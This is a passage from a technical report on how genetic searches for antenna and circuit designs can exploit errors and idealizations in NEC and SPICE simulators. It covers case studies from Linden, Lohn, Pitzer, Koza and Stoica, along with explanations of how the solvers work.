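| Both 12.7 mm | 2.22 dBi, 286 ohms | 2.22 dBi, 286 ohms | 2.22 dBi, 286 ohms |
| 2.05 mm (fed) and 12.7 mm | 2.21 dBi, 530 ohms | 0.69 dBi, 375 ohms | 1.59 dBi, 463 ohms |
| The same, with almost twice as many segments | 2.21 dBi, 528 ohms | 0.56 dBi, 364 ohms | 1.53 dBi, 456 ohms |

For the unequal wires, the formula gives about 533 ohms. NEC-2 underestimated the antenna's gain by about 1.5 dB and NEC-4 by 0.6 dB, and using more segments made both errors slightly larger. But with only five segments on each long wire, NEC-4 gave 2.64 dBi, 0.4 dB too high. The computed gain can therefore be too high or too low depending on how the user divides the wires.

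Cebik also used NEC-4 to model a square loop with wires of different diameters joined at right angles, varying the number of segments per side from 21 to 121. The gain varied by no more than 0.02 dB. The reactance, the part of the impedance associated with stored rather than absorbed energy, drifted from −13 to +22 ohms and was still changing at 121 segments per side. A steady gain is therefore weak evidence that the impedance is correct.

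Close wires can also inflate the computed gain. In *Close-Spaced Wires*, Cebik moved an unfed wire from 30 to 5 centimetres away from a 14-megahertz dipole. The gain changed by less than 0.06 dB in MININEC but rose by more than 1 dB in NEC-4. He then added a wire 10 centimetres in front of the fed element of a three-element Yagi. When the fed element was 1.5 times as long as the extra wire, NEC-4's gain rose from 8.08 to 9.35 dBi, while MININEC's fell slightly. At a ratio of 4 to 3, NEC-4's gain fell to 6.81 dBi. A search for gain using NEC-4 would have favored the first ratio and discarded the second, although MININEC showed little difference between them.

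Those Yagi models had misaligned segments, a mistake that Cebik called common among amateurs. When he used more segments and aligned them, the false gain from the first wire shrank to about 0.2 dB, even at a closer spacing of 7.6 centimetres. The error from the wire with the four-to-three ratio also shrank, but that wire still lowered the gain by 0.7 dB at that spacing.

Cebik compared codes with one another, not with built antennas, so MININEC could be responsible for part of the disagreement. Burke's tests confirm one physical cause. As two wires approach each other, the current crowds toward or away from the facing sides, contrary to the assumption that it is equally strong all around each wire. Burke modeled a line of two parallel wires, whose impedance is known exactly. None of the thin-wire kernels matched the known value once the wires' centers were less than about two diameters apart.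 A model that covered the wires with small surface patches matched it down to 1.1 diameters, but needed 400 patches along each wire and eight around it. But crowding cannot explain all of Cebik's results, since NEC-4 and MININEC began to disagree at spacings of eight to ten diameters.

MININEC can fail when wires are close together. In *Testing the Fringes of Modeling Programs*, Cebik narrowed the gap between the thin, equal wires of a folded dipole to 9.5 millimetres. NEC-2 and NEC-4 both gave a plausible 290 ohms. Three of five MININEC-based programs gave between 1 and 15 ohms, and the other two were right only because their programmers had added a correction for close wires. In the same series, Cebik also used NEC-2 to model a Yagi for 420 to 450 megahertz whose segments were as short as 2.6 times the wire radius. The results were shifted by about 5 megahertz, a little over 1 percent,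 until he switched on the extended kernel.

### What changed from NEC-2 to NEC-5

NEC-4 places the current filament on the wire's surface and the match points on its axis, the reverse of NEC-2. The difference matters where a wire changes thickness. According to Burke, NEC-2 converges to a wrong solution at such a step, while NEC-4 converges toward the correct behavior.

NEC-5 is almost a complete rewrite. It balances an approximation of the electric field's integral between the centers of neighboring segments, rather than the field at isolated points as earlier versions did. It calculates the field from electric and magnetic potentials and assumes that the current varies linearly from one junction to the next. Its kernel closely approximates a current spread evenly around the wire's surface, so very short segments no longer make the solution unstable. The feed sits at a junction between segments,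 and the impedance hardly changes when the segments next to the feed have unusual lengths.

The new method also corrects a serious fault with small loops. The field due to charge must add up to zero around any closed loop. NEC-4 samples this field at only one point per segment, so the total is not quite zero, and the remainder acts like a voltage that drives a false current around the loop. In NEC-5, the formulation guarantees that the contributions cancel. Burke found that NEC-4 could calculate a negative input resistance for small upright loops close to the ground, which would mean that an antenna with no power source of its own was sending power into its feed. The Spanish magazine warns of zero or negative values in NEC-2 for loops with a perimeter below 0.05 wavelengths.

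A search could easily exploit such a fault. Input power is proportional to input resistance, so the computed gain can grow without limit as the computed resistance falls toward zero before turning negative.

NEC-5 still assumes that the current is equally strong all around the wire, so very close wires remain a problem unless the user models their surfaces with patches. NEC-4 needs fewer segments than NEC-5 to model a dipole accurately, because its sine and cosine terms fit the current better than NEC-5's straight lines do. Burke therefore thinks NEC-4 may be better for Yagis, whose performance depends on accurate resonant frequencies.

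### Solvers in use in 2025 and 2026

Designers still use all of these codes, often through newer programs built around them. PyPI's *Python NEC2++ Module* lets scripts use the NEC-2 method, which suits automated search. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory still licenses NEC-4.2 and NEC-5, but it no longer maintains NEC-5, and the graphical interface does not run on Windows 11. An outside programmer, Roy Lewallen, made the recent bug fixes.

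MININEC also treats wires as thin, but it represents the current as a series of constant steps. The original report, *MININEC*, calls its method a modified Galerkin procedure. A Galerkin procedure balances the equation over stretches of wire instead of at single points, weighting it by the same functions that represent the current. Schlatterbeck's *Python version of the original MININEC Antenna Optimization code* is a rewrite of the program for current computers.

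*The End of the NEC Era*, a 2026 article by the maker of the competing simulator AN-SOF, lists the engines behind popular design programs. EZNEC supports versions up to NEC-5, 4NEC2 supports versions up to NEC-4.2, and MMANA-GAL uses only MININEC. AN-SOF uses a separately written moment method, which the company calls conformal. The company says this method avoids the older codes' errors at bent wires, but it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The choice of engine matters for evolved antennas because two programs can compute gains that differ by more than 1 dB from the same list of wires.

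## Evolved antennas and simulator error: the recorded cases

Some published evolved antennas have been checked more thoroughly than others. Measurements of several that Linden designed show how far the simulations were off. Nobody built the Yagi in a 2006 Air Force thesis, but basic physics rules out its computed gain. Other reported improvements are supported only by simulation.

### A known simplification: the ground plane

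Linden optimized his crooked-wire antenna over a simulated infinite metal plane, knowing that the real one would stand on a square sheet 1.2 metres wide. NEC-2 could simulate an antenna over the infinite plane in a few seconds, but an accurate model of the sheet took more than 24 hours, far too long for a search.

In one vertical slice through the radiation pattern, the gain varied by about 1 dB in the simulation, which assumed an infinite plane, and by about 5 dB in measurement. Across all four slices, it varied by about 4 dB in simulation and 6 dB in measurement. Linden attributed the extra variation to waves reflecting from the edges of the sheet, and he tested this by simulating the finished antenna over a finite plane. The simulated peaks and dips then appeared at the same angles as the measured ones, but were somewhat larger.

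Both a measurement and a more complete simulation therefore show the error. This is not a case of simulator exploitation, however, because the antenna's good performance did not depend on the edges being left out of the simulation. With the edges present, it still covered the sky from 10 degrees above the horizon with circular polarization. The edges also affected an antenna of quite different shape, the vertical wire with a folded loop. Its computed gain varied by less than 1.25 dB over the hemisphere, but its measured gain varied by up to 4 dB over nearly all of it, with the same kind of ripples.

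The simplification made the last part of the search less useful. The fitness function summed the squared deviations from the average gain, so it rewarded improvements of a small fraction of a decibel. In simulation, the antenna Linden built deviated from its average gain by about 0.5 dB, and the best design from his later runs by about 0.4 dB. Ripples of several decibels would probably hide that improvement in a measurement over the same sheet.

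His measurements also could not reveal an error that raised the computed gain equally in all directions, because they recorded how gain varied with direction but not its absolute level. Such an error would hardly have helped a design win this search, which scored designs on how even their gain was, but in a search for maximum gain it would add its full amount to a design's score.

### Two searches for a radio-telescope feed

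Astronomers wanted to use the 305-metre Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to look for hydrogen in the early universe. They needed a feed, the small antenna that collects waves reflected by the dish, for frequencies from 219 to 251 megahertz. Because nearby radio and television towers caused interference, the most important requirement was that the side and back lobes be at least 25 dB weaker than the main beam.

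Linden evolved a Yagi for this purpose and measured a one-sixth scale model at six times the frequencies, since an antenna behaves almost identically when its size and the wavelength shrink by the same factor. The table compares the simulation with the measurements, converted back to full-scale frequencies.

| Property | Computed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest side lobe at 219 MHz, below main beam | 24.1 dB | 18 dB |
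| Strongest side lobe at 235 MHz, below main beam | 27.5 dB | 28 dB |
| VSWR at 219 MHz | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| VSWR at 235 MHz | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| VSWR near 251 MHz | 8.5 | 3.5 to 3.7 |

The simulation closely matched the measurements in the middle of the band but was less accurate at the edges, where the impedance match was better than predicted and the side lobes at 219 megahertz were worse. The measured gain was slightly below 10 dB, compared with a computed 10.4 to 11.0 dB, but correcting for reflected power removed most of the difference. Nothing in these results suggests that the search had found a serious fault in NEC-2.

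Lohn, Kraus and colleagues took up the same problem in 2001 with a much larger search, described in *Evolutionary Optimization of Yagi-Uda Antennas*. They ran a genetic algorithm 13 times, each time with 6,000 antennas over 100 generations. Their best design was 5.75 metres long and had a gain of 10.58 dB at 235 megahertz, or 12.52 dB after they replaced its reflector with a metal plate. Both gains were computed, and the paper reports no measurements.

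Their search could have produced invalid models. It divided every wire into segments of fixed length, about 12 centimetres, and allowed element lengths down to zero. An element a few millimetres long would be about as long as it is thick, which violates the thin-wire approximation. The winner avoided this problem because its shortest element was 27 centimetres long and its wire radius was 3 millimetres.

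The paper gives the wavelength at 235 megahertz as 1.195 metres, which is actually the wavelength at 251 megahertz. This error helped a little, because segments based on the correct value, 1.276 metres, would have slightly exceeded NEC's usual limit of a tenth of a wavelength at the top of the band.

The winner's real weakness came from the fitness function, which left out side and back lobes because Lohn and colleagues expected them to shrink as the main beam grew. In the winning design without the metal plate, these lobes reached 3.07 dB at 235 megahertz, only 7.5 dB below the main beam instead of the required 25 dB. Even with a perfect simulator, the search would have chosen the same kind of antenna. The comparison with Linden's feed is also uneven, because his search had to give up some gain to suppress the side lobes.

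### Pitzer's 53-decibel Yagi

Pitzer (2006) started from the 2001 design in a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *A Platform for Antenna Optimization with Numerical Electromagnetics Code*, which linked NEC-4 to a commercial optimization program called iSIGHT. The abstract reports Yagi antennas that exceed the main-beam gain of previous designs by up to 40 dB. Pitzer's best antenna was only 1.68 metres long and had a computed gain of 53.00 dB at 251 megahertz, compared with 10.51 dB for the 2001 antenna at the same frequency.

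A standard formula relates an antenna's gain G, as a plain ratio, to its effective aperture A, the area from which it collects power out of a passing wave:

G = 4πA / λ², so A = Gλ² / 4π.

A gain of 53 dB is a ratio of about 199,500, and the wavelength at 251 megahertz is 1.194 metres. The effective aperture would therefore have to be

A = 199,500 × 1.194² / 12.57 ≈ 22,650 square metres.

A perfectly efficient dish with this aperture would be 170 metres across. By the same formula, the 2001 antenna's 10.58 dB at 235 megahertz requires an aperture of only 1.5 square metres.

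A wire antenna can collect power from an area much larger than its own metal, so this comparison does not settle the matter by itself. The effect has a limit, however. Linden cites a rule that an antenna is in supergain when its gain, as a ratio, exceeds twice its largest dimension divided by the wavelength. Moderate supergain is achievable. One Yagi that Linden built had a measured gain of 17 dB, about 7 dB above the threshold. Pitzer's elements could be at most 1 metre long, so his antenna measured no more than about 2 metres in any direction. The threshold for that size is about 5 dB, and the computed gain is 48 dB above it. Resistance in real wires would prevent the enormous stored fields that such a gain requires.

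Pitzer does not report building or measuring the antenna. Pitzer writes in the thesis that comparing a simulated antenna with a built one would validate the process, but concludes that the improvement over earlier Yagis validates it, even though that result is impossible.

The cause of the error remains unknown. An underestimate of the input power would inflate the computed gain, but if the antenna's true gain were about 10.5 dB, NEC's value for the input power would have had to be too low by a factor of nearly 18,000. The Yagi input file in the appendix describes an ordinary example about 5.7 metres long, not the evolved antenna, so it cannot show whether the evolved antenna broke a modeling rule.

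The fault may also lie outside NEC. In Pitzer's setup, iSIGHT read results from positions the user had marked in NEC's text output, so a misplaced mark could give a false score. Linden warns that bugs in genetic algorithm programs are often hard to notice because the search still appears to progress normally.

Pitzer also cut the number of directions in which NEC calculated the gain. Calculating 360 directions took about 3 seconds per antenna, while three could take as little as 0.15 seconds, which saves 79 hours over 100,000 antennas. During the Yagi search, NEC calculated only five directions, 45 degrees apart. That is too few to calculate the total radiated power. Comparing that total with the input power could have exposed the error while the search was running.

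This is the strongest candidate for simulator exploitation among these antennas. The search began with a design of plausible gain and moved to one with an impossible gain, as one would expect if it were selecting for a simulator fault. The evidence is indirect because it rests on the gain being physically impossible, not on a measurement or a second solver. An error in the link between the programs would produce the same pattern.

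### What designers have reported about faults in NEC

Pitzer presents the 53 dB as a success and mentions no fault in the simulator. Linden gives the clearest first-hand account of a search going wrong. When he optimized Yagis for gain, the genetic algorithm produced antennas with extraordinarily low impedances. He believed they were in supergain and could not be built, so he added VSWR to the fitness function.

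That account is a judgement based on physics, since Linden did not build the suspect antennas. The problem it describes is also different from a programming bug, because NEC can include wire resistance if the user specifies it and may still solve its equations correctly if the user does not.

Pitzer's search also tried to minimize VSWR, but this did not protect it. He gives a VSWR of 1.20, a nearly perfect match, for the 53-decibel antenna. But he also writes that iSIGHT could not handle imaginary numbers, which are normally needed to calculate VSWR from an impedance, so the reported match is doubtful as well.

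### The Mars Odyssey antenna

NASA's Mars Odyssey spacecraft carried an antenna for communicating with landers and rovers at 400 to 438 megahertz. Its four wires spiral around a common axis, and each receives the same signal a quarter of a cycle after the one before. The antenna was designed for free space, but it sits next to a large aluminium fuel tank. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Quadrifilar Helical and Yagi-Uda Antennas*, Lohn, Kraus and colleagues evolved a replacement with a rough model of the tank in every simulation.

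Only one of five runs beat their model of the existing antenna. The winning design had about a quarter of that antenna's volume, and they report 93 percent more gain at 400 megahertz and 48 percent more at 438 megahertz. They calculated these percentages by dividing one decibel figure by another, but decibels are logarithmic, so the percentages don't measure the change in power. Pitzer made the same kind of comparison for his Yagi, and it also appears in the 2001 Yagi paper.

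| Antenna and frequency | New gain | Earlier gain | Reported comparison | Actual ratio of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Odyssey, 400 MHz | 3.77 dB | 1.95 dB | 93% higher | 1.52 |
| Mars Odyssey, 438 MHz | 2.82 dB | 1.90 dB | 48% higher | 1.24 |
| 2001 Yagi over a metal plate, 251 MHz | 11.15 dB | 10.34 dB | 7.8% higher | 1.2 |
| Pitzer's Yagi, 251 MHz | 53.00 dB | 10.51 dB | over 500% of the earlier gain | 17,700 |

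The Mars Odyssey comparison has a more serious problem. The specification required a VSWR of 2 or less, but the simulated version of the spacecraft's antenna had values from 77 to 104. At a VSWR of 77, an antenna reflects about 95 percent of the power back down the cable. A working spacecraft antenna is very unlikely to be that bad, so the model was probably wrong. Lohn and colleagues call the model reasonable but imprecise, and were still trying to obtain better specifications from the manufacturer.

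The evolved antenna had a VSWR between 4.92 and 20.00. The search scored antennas against a second population of targets for gain, VSWR and volume, which evolved alongside them and became harder as the antennas improved. The upper figure is 20 because the hardest VSWR target was 20, and the search gave no credit for a better match.

The gain NEC computes does not account for power reflected before it enters the antenna. Reflection reduces the gain by 2.5 dB at a VSWR of 4.92 and by 7.4 dB at a VSWR of 20. If the existing antenna had the computed gain of 1.95 dB at 400 megahertz and met its VSWR specification, its gain after reflection would be about 1.4 dB. The evolved antenna's would be at most 1.3 dB. The reported improvement could therefore vanish even if NEC calculated both gains correctly.

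Lohn and colleagues report no measurement of the evolved antenna, so its simulated gain is neither confirmed nor known to result from exploiting the simulator. NASA engineers did build and measure a later evolved antenna for the Space Technology 5 mission.

### A loaded dipole made by genetic programming

Genetic programming can produce wire antennas as well as circuits. In *Automated Synthesis of a Fixed-Length Loaded Symmetric Dipole Antenna*, Koza, Al-Sakran and colleagues (2007) evolved programs that build half of an antenna along a straight line by laying down wire or inserting inductors and capacitors. The other half is a mirror image. They aimed to beat the gain of a 42-inch commercial antenna from Cisco, rated at 12 dBi.

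The search used about 240,000 programs and scored each only by the gain that NEC-4 calculated at one frequency. The best gain rose from 8.92 dBi in the initial population to 12.43 dBi in generation 31. For a dipole of length L with the same current all along it, Koza and colleagues estimate the maximum practical gain as

10 log₁₀(2L / λ) = 10 log₁₀(2 × 8.7) ≈ 12.41 dBi.

The computed gain is about 0.02 dB above this figure. This excess is not evidence of a simulator error, because the formula gives an estimate for one particular current distribution, not a strict limit. The result is physically plausible, unlike Pitzer's 53 dB.

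The simulated result would still be optimistic for a built antenna. The paper's example input file describes an inductor with no resistance, whereas real inductors turn some power into heat. The file's wire has a radius of 0.5 millimetres at a simulated frequency of 300 megahertz. Scaled to the intended 2,450 megahertz, the wire would be only 0.12 millimetres in diameter, in an antenna more than a metre long.

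Koza and colleagues checked the finished design's gain at neighboring frequencies, because a sudden drop would have raised doubts about whether the antenna was practical. The gain fell to 11.39 dBi at 2,400 megahertz and 10.34 dBi at 2,500 megahertz, which they considered reasonable. Both values are below the commercial antenna's rated 12 dBi, but Cisco's data sheet gives only the peak gain over the band, so the two antennas cannot be compared at those frequencies. Koza and colleagues did not report building the antenna or simulating it with a second solver.

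## How circuit simulators work and what evolved circuits exploit in them

The inductor in Koza's simulated dipole had no resistance. Idealized components like this are also common in SPICE. A search that chooses both the components and their connections has many ways to exploit what the idealizations leave out.

### From a netlist to voltages

SPICE looks for a set of voltages at which all the currents in a circuit balance. By Kirchhoff's current law, as much current must flow into each junction of wires, or node, as flows out. Each component has a formula that gives its current from the voltages at its terminals. A resistor follows Ohm's law. A simple diode, which conducts in one direction only, follows

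I = I_s (e^(V/V_T) − 1),

where V is the voltage across the diode, I_s is a tiny constant of the part, and V_T is about 0.026 volts at room temperature.

Suppose a 5-volt supply feeds a diode through a 1,000-ohm resistor, and I_s is 10⁻¹⁴ amperes. The only unknown is the voltage V between the resistor and the diode. Kirchhoff's law requires

(5 − V) / 1000 = 10⁻¹⁴ (e^(V/0.02585) − 1).

SPICE solves such equations by Newton's method. It starts with a guess for V, replaces the diode's curve with its tangent at that guess, solves the resulting linear circuit and uses the answer as the next guess. From a first guess of 0.7 volts, the next three are 0.69348, 0.69251 and 0.69249 volts, and the current settles at 4.31 milliamperes. The final voltage and current are the circuit's operating point. In a larger circuit, each iteration solves a system of linear equations for all the nodes at once.

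The iteration never reaches the exact answer, so SPICE needs a rule for stopping. The usual rule, given in Kundert and Clifford's *Achieving Accurate Results with a Circuit Simulator*, is that the last change in each node voltage must be smaller than 1 microvolt plus 0.1 percent of that voltage, and the current through each nonlinear device must pass a similar test. In the example, a change of up to 0.69 millivolts is acceptable. The change from the first new guess to the second is 0.97 millivolts, which is too large, but the next change is 0.02 millivolts, which is small enough. The rule assumes that two successive answers that are close to each other are also close to the true one, as the lecture notes *Introducing nonlinear elements* explain.

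Newton's method can fail if it starts from a poor guess. Cadence's *PSpice User Guide* (2019), the manual for a commercial version of SPICE, warns that convergence is certain only from a point near the answer, and that there is no way to measure how near is near enough. If the diode calculation starts from zero volts, the next guess is almost 5 volts, where the formula gives a current of about 10⁷⁰ amperes. Each later iteration lowers the guess by only 0.026 volts. Practical simulators limit large jumps like the first one.

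Simulators also alter the circuit to make it easier to solve. SPICE adds a tiny conductance called gmin, normally 10⁻¹² siemens (a resistance of a trillion ohms), across each junction inside a diode or transistor. If the iteration still fails, the simulator can start with a much larger gmin and reduce it gradually, using each solution as the starting point for the next. In PSpice, according to Cadence, gmin starts at 10¹⁰ times its normal value, equivalent to a 100-ohm resistor, and falls tenfold at each step. If that fails too, PSpice restores gmin to its normal value and changes the power supplies in steps instead.

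To simulate behavior over time, SPICE must also handle components whose current depends on how fast a voltage changes. For a capacitor C and a short time step h, the simplest approximation is

I ≈ C (V_new − V_old) / h.

SPICE then solves the whole circuit at every step. If a capacitor discharges through a resistor with a time constant of 1 millisecond, 36.8 percent of its voltage remains after 1 millisecond. This simple method gives 38.6 percent with ten steps and 50 percent with one. The trapezoidal method, which averages the current at the start and end of each step, gives 36.8 percent with ten steps. Kundert and Clifford explain that such errors die out in some circuits but accumulate in others, including oscillators and circuits that store charge.

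To calculate a frequency response, SPICE assumes that signals are very small and replaces every component with its straight-line approximation at the operating point. An amplifier with a gain of 1,000 therefore shows an output of 1,000 volts for a 1-volt input, even if it runs on a 15-volt supply.

### Growing a circuit from a wire

Koza's group began with an embryonic circuit, typically a signal source, a load and one modifiable wire. Some functions in each candidate program replaced a wire with a component and calculated its value. Others changed the topology by duplicating a component in series or in parallel, or by connecting distant points.

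A short program might turn the wire into a 1,000-ohm resistor, duplicate the resistor in parallel and then turn the copy into a capacitor. Duplication originally kept the component's value, so copying a 1,000-ohm resistor in series produced 2,000 ohms in total. Because nearby functions in a program usually build neighboring parts of the circuit, crossover can transfer a useful group of components from one circuit to another. Koza, Jones and colleagues point out in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* that crossover often breaks connections between distant points.

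Once the program had finished, the group's software wrote the circuit as a netlist and passed it to a modified version of SPICE. The fitness function typically added up the differences between the simulated voltages at chosen points and their targets, so zero was a perfect score. Many of the circuits were so strange that SPICE could not simulate them. In its 1999 work, Koza's group gave such circuits a fixed penalty of 100 million each, which made them very unlikely to become parents.

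### Components without limits

SPICE's standard components do not burn out. As an illustration, suppose a search has to turn the diode circuit above into a steady voltage source. It may change only the resistor, and its score depends on how little the voltage across the diode drops when a load draws 1 milliampere. The diode formula gives these results:

| Resistor | Output voltage | Drop under load | Diode current without load | Heat in diode |
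|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ohms | 0.69 V | 6.8 mV | 4.3 mA | 3 mW |
| 10 ohms | 0.81 V | 0.06 mV | 0.42 A | 0.34 W |
| 0.1 ohms | 0.93 V | 0.0006 mV | 41 A | 38 W |

The search would choose the 0.1-ohm resistor because it makes the output about 10,000 times steadier than the 1,000-ohm one does. A small signal diode can typically carry a few hundred milliamperes, so 41 amperes would destroy it almost at once.

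Part of this advantage arises because the model also omits the diode's internal resistance. Adding 0.5 ohms to the model raises the drop for the 0.1-ohm resistor to 0.08 millivolts, more than 100 times the earlier figure. But the smallest resistor still gives the best score, and the diode would still have to survive about 7 amperes and 30 watts. A better formula for the current doesn't fix this, because the score doesn't account for whether the diode is destroyed.

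The blog post *evolutionary algorithms and analog electronic circuits* documents a similar case, a search for an inverter, which is a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high. The search could use up to four components, including common small transistors and resistors from 0.1 ohms to 10 megohms. Its fitness function considered only the output voltage as the input rose from 0 to 5 volts. After 2,049 generations, the winner had nearly the right response and resembled a standard design. But it drew up to 200 milliamperes from the supply and sent 210 milliamperes into the base, or control terminal, of a 2N3904 transistor. The post concludes that a real 2N3904 would probably break.

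The same post describes an evolved voltage reference with a 20-ohm resistor that drew a large current. Replacing it with a 10,000-ohm resistor cut the supply current to between 0.5 and 1.4 milliamperes, but the output fell to 1.3 volts, below the 2.5-volt target. A later evolved reference drew little current in simulation, and the author built it from real parts. *building an evolved voltage reference* reports that the physical circuit produced 1.362 volts, 4 percent less than the simulated 1.42.

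Koza and colleagues write that none of their earlier runs removed circuits that drew enormous currents. Those runs also typically allowed resistor and capacitor values to vary over about ten orders of magnitude, whereas practical designs use a range of about three. They had deliberately left out this practical design knowledge to show how much genetic programming could do without it. In later runs they discarded circuits with excessive current.

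### Transistor models outside their range

A transistor model is a set of formulas with parameters fitted to a type of device. Kundert and Clifford describe several models for MOSFETs, transistors in which the voltage on the gate terminal controls the current between two other terminals. The simplest model is fast but generally too inaccurate to use. Some of the others do not conserve charge, and one that does is too inaccurate in its output resistance for analog work.

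Output resistance matters because it limits an amplifier's gain. Kundert and Clifford give the example of an inverter made from two MOSFETs whose models have infinite output resistance. Over a range of output voltages, the currents balance equally well, so the equations have no single solution. Adding gmin usually solves this problem for the simulator. But gmin then also limits the gain. If each transistor's current changes by 1 milliampere per volt at its gate, the simulated gain is about

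10⁻³ / 10⁻¹² = 10⁹.

A real stage of this kind has a gain of perhaps tens or hundreds. A search for high gain that used such a model would score this circuit very highly, but the score would depend on a conductance that exists only to help the simulator converge.

Professional models are much better, but McConaghy and Gielen regard them as permanently inadequate in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*. A model may need hundreds of parameters and has to work for several manufacturing processes. Known flaws include abrupt changes where a transistor passes from one operating region to another. A search could score an artificial jump in current as useful amplification, though McConaghy and Gielen don't name an evolved circuit that exploited this. The inverter with the overloaded 2N3904 is a near example, because its simulated behavior at 210 milliamperes of base current depends on formulas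 applied well beyond the transistor's normal use.

The evidence is better for deliberately simplified simulators. Žaloudek and Sekanina evolved logic circuits with up to four inputs, using a specialized simulator that was much faster than SPICE but less accurate. They restricted the search to designs they considered reasonable, for which they expected the simulator to be accurate enough. Some of the evolved circuits still behaved incorrectly when they checked them.

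A simplified model sometimes works well enough. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues sped up their search for logic gates by using a simpler transistor model than the manufacturer's. Measurements on a finished chip showed that the model was accurate enough for this purpose, although the researchers expected it to be inadequate for very fast circuits.

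### Wrong solutions and missed ones

SPICE can stop at a wrong answer because it decides when to stop by comparing each guess with the previous one. If an iteration makes little progress, SPICE may stop even though the currents at a node do not balance. Kundert and Clifford call this false convergence and say that a good simulator should check Kirchhoff's current law directly.

The tolerances can be large compared with the signals in sensitive circuits. At a node near 15 volts, the rule accepts a last change of up to 15 millivolts, which is 1,500 times the 10-microvolt input signals that Koza and colleagues used to test their candidate amplifiers. The remaining error is usually far below the tolerance because Newton's method converges very quickly once it is near a solution, but this does not help when an evolved circuit keeps the iteration from getting near one.

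McConaghy and Gielen include convergence among their reasons for distrusting SPICE, but give no example of an evolved circuit that was selected because of a false solution. Such an advantage would probably be harder to inherit than one gained from a missing current limit. A small change in a component can alter the path of the iteration and remove the error, whereas a circuit that relies on unlimited current can pass that reliance to its descendants.

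A convergence failure can also eliminate a good circuit. If all failed simulations receive the same fixed penalty, a sound design whose simulation needed a better starting guess scores as badly as a useless one. Engineers deal with such failures by supplying likely voltages, adjusting tolerances or correcting a model, but a search through millions of unfamiliar topologies has to use settings chosen in advance.

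Some errors come from the convergence aids. A capacitor of 1 picofarad charged to 5 volts would initially lose voltage at 5 volts per second through gmin alone. This leakage is negligible in most circuits, but not in one that must hold its charge for a second.

### Missing wires and stray capacitance

A plain netlist also leaves out the effect of one connection on another. On a chip, two neighboring wires form a small capacitor, which engineers call a parasitic because nobody intended it. A stray capacitance of 1 picofarad across a 10-megohm resistor starts to bypass it at

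1 / (2π × 10⁷ × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 16,000 hertz.

Without the capacitor in the netlist, the simulated resistor works equally well at any frequency, so searches with very large resistor values are especially likely to produce circuits that depend on the capacitor being left out.

Designers can calculate the parasitics only after they have drawn the layout, the pattern of shapes that form the chip's components and wires. Ordinarily, according to McConaghy and Gielen, they may ignore parasitics in the first design, then add the most important ones and adjust the component values if performance has suffered. Koza's group tried evolving a circuit and its layout together. This took about 30 times as long, and the software still ran SPICE without first extracting the parasitics from the layout.

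That work shows the omission but not how much it would have affected a real chip. Stoica and colleagues wrote in 2004 that nobody had previously fabricated a chip from an evolved topology, so no measurements could have exposed such a failure.

### Behavior that nobody tested

The best-documented failures come from tests that were too narrow. Stoica and colleagues describe three logic gates that passed the tests in their fitness functions but failed others:

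- An OR gate switched its output on correctly, but switched it off very slowly. The search had tested the inputs in only one order, which did not include the slow transitions.
- An AND gate worked with a fixed capacitor as its load. Its output voltage deteriorated when it had to drive a copy of itself, as gates in a larger circuit must.
- A NAND gate gave correct outputs when its inputs changed within microseconds, but wrong ones when simulated over seconds.

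Stoica and colleagues had found other gates that worked only if their inputs changed before stored charge leaked away. Engineers take for granted that a logic gate will also work with slow signals, but a fitness function has to test for it.

Further simulations revealed the problems with these gates, so SPICE was not at fault. The gates therefore differ from the inverter that would have burned out its transistor.

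The same weakness affected Koza's computational circuits, which compute functions such as square roots. The early searches used DC sweeps, which calculate the settled output for a series of steady inputs. In *Use of Time-Domain Simulations in Automatic Synthesis of Computational Circuits Using GP*, Mydlowec and Koza (2000) warn that a circuit evolved this way may not compute the function correctly as its input changes. They switched to simulations over time, which take much longer to run.

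Even a complete set of tests can mislead a search if the tests are weighted badly. Koza and colleagues give the example of an amplifier scored equally on gain, distortion and bias (an unwanted constant offset in the output). A plain wire adds neither distortion nor bias, so it scores very well. Almost any change to the wire lowers its score, so the search can get stuck on circuits that do not amplify. The fault is in the weights, because SPICE predicts the wire's behavior correctly. Koza and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a large reward for even 10 decibels of gain.

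### Does topology search cheat more than sizing?

McConaghy and Gielen based their criticism on their experience bringing analog design software into industrial use. They call a result a "cheat" if its measured performance is good but inspection shows that the design is useless, for instance because nobody could build it. Their example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. Such transistors conduct weakly and can act as large resistors, but they take up a lot of space on a chip. A fitness function that ignores area and shape does not penalize them.

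The remedy is to limit the ratio of width to length. But an engineer must first notice the problem, then add the constraint and run the search again, and the next winning design may have a different defect. McConaghy and Gielen argue that this problem is worse in topology search than in sizing, because topology search covers a much larger space of designs, and more of them lie where SPICE is unreliable.

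In a sizing problem, an engineer has already chosen the topology and knows each transistor's role, such as acting as a switch or supplying a steady current. The software can require each transistor to stay in the operating region needed for its role. Genetic programming does not assign roles in advance, so it has no such limits to enforce.

Human designers use the same simulator successfully because they know its weaknesses. According to McConaghy and Gielen, designers avoid operating regions where the models are poor and usually start from topologies that have already worked on real chips. They also make performance depend on the ratio between two matched components where possible. Manufacturing may change the values of both by 10 to 20 percent, but the mismatch between neighbors on one chip is only 1 or 2 percent. A model error that affects both components equally can cancel in the same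 way. SPICE's errors can therefore be small for the designs people normally use and very large for others.

This explanation is convincing, but McConaghy and Gielen do not count cheats in comparable searches of the two kinds, so their claim about frequency rests on professional judgement. Sizing alone can also go badly wrong. The diode circuit with 41 amperes has the same topology as the sensible version and differs only in its resistor value.

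A circuit evolved with a free topology can still work when built. Stoica and colleagues evolved a logic gate that works as either NAND or NOR depending on its supply voltage, for which no conventional design was available. For this circuit, they tested all the input changes that should alter the output, extended the simulations to 1.5 seconds and allowed inputs to connect only to transistor gates. They then checked the winner with the manufacturer's full transistor model and had it made on a chip, where its behavior agreed very well with the simulation. However, a logic gate is a fairly forgiving test of SPICE because its output only has to be clearly high or low, whereas an analog amplifier or voltage reference has to produce the right value.

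## Setting up the search so that unbuildable designs score badly

Stoica and colleagues evolved a NAND/NOR gate that worked on a chip, partly because they restricted the connections the search could make and partly because they tested the gate more thoroughly than earlier ones. However, restricting connections can exclude good designs, and extra tests multiply the number of simulations.

### Rules for wire shapes

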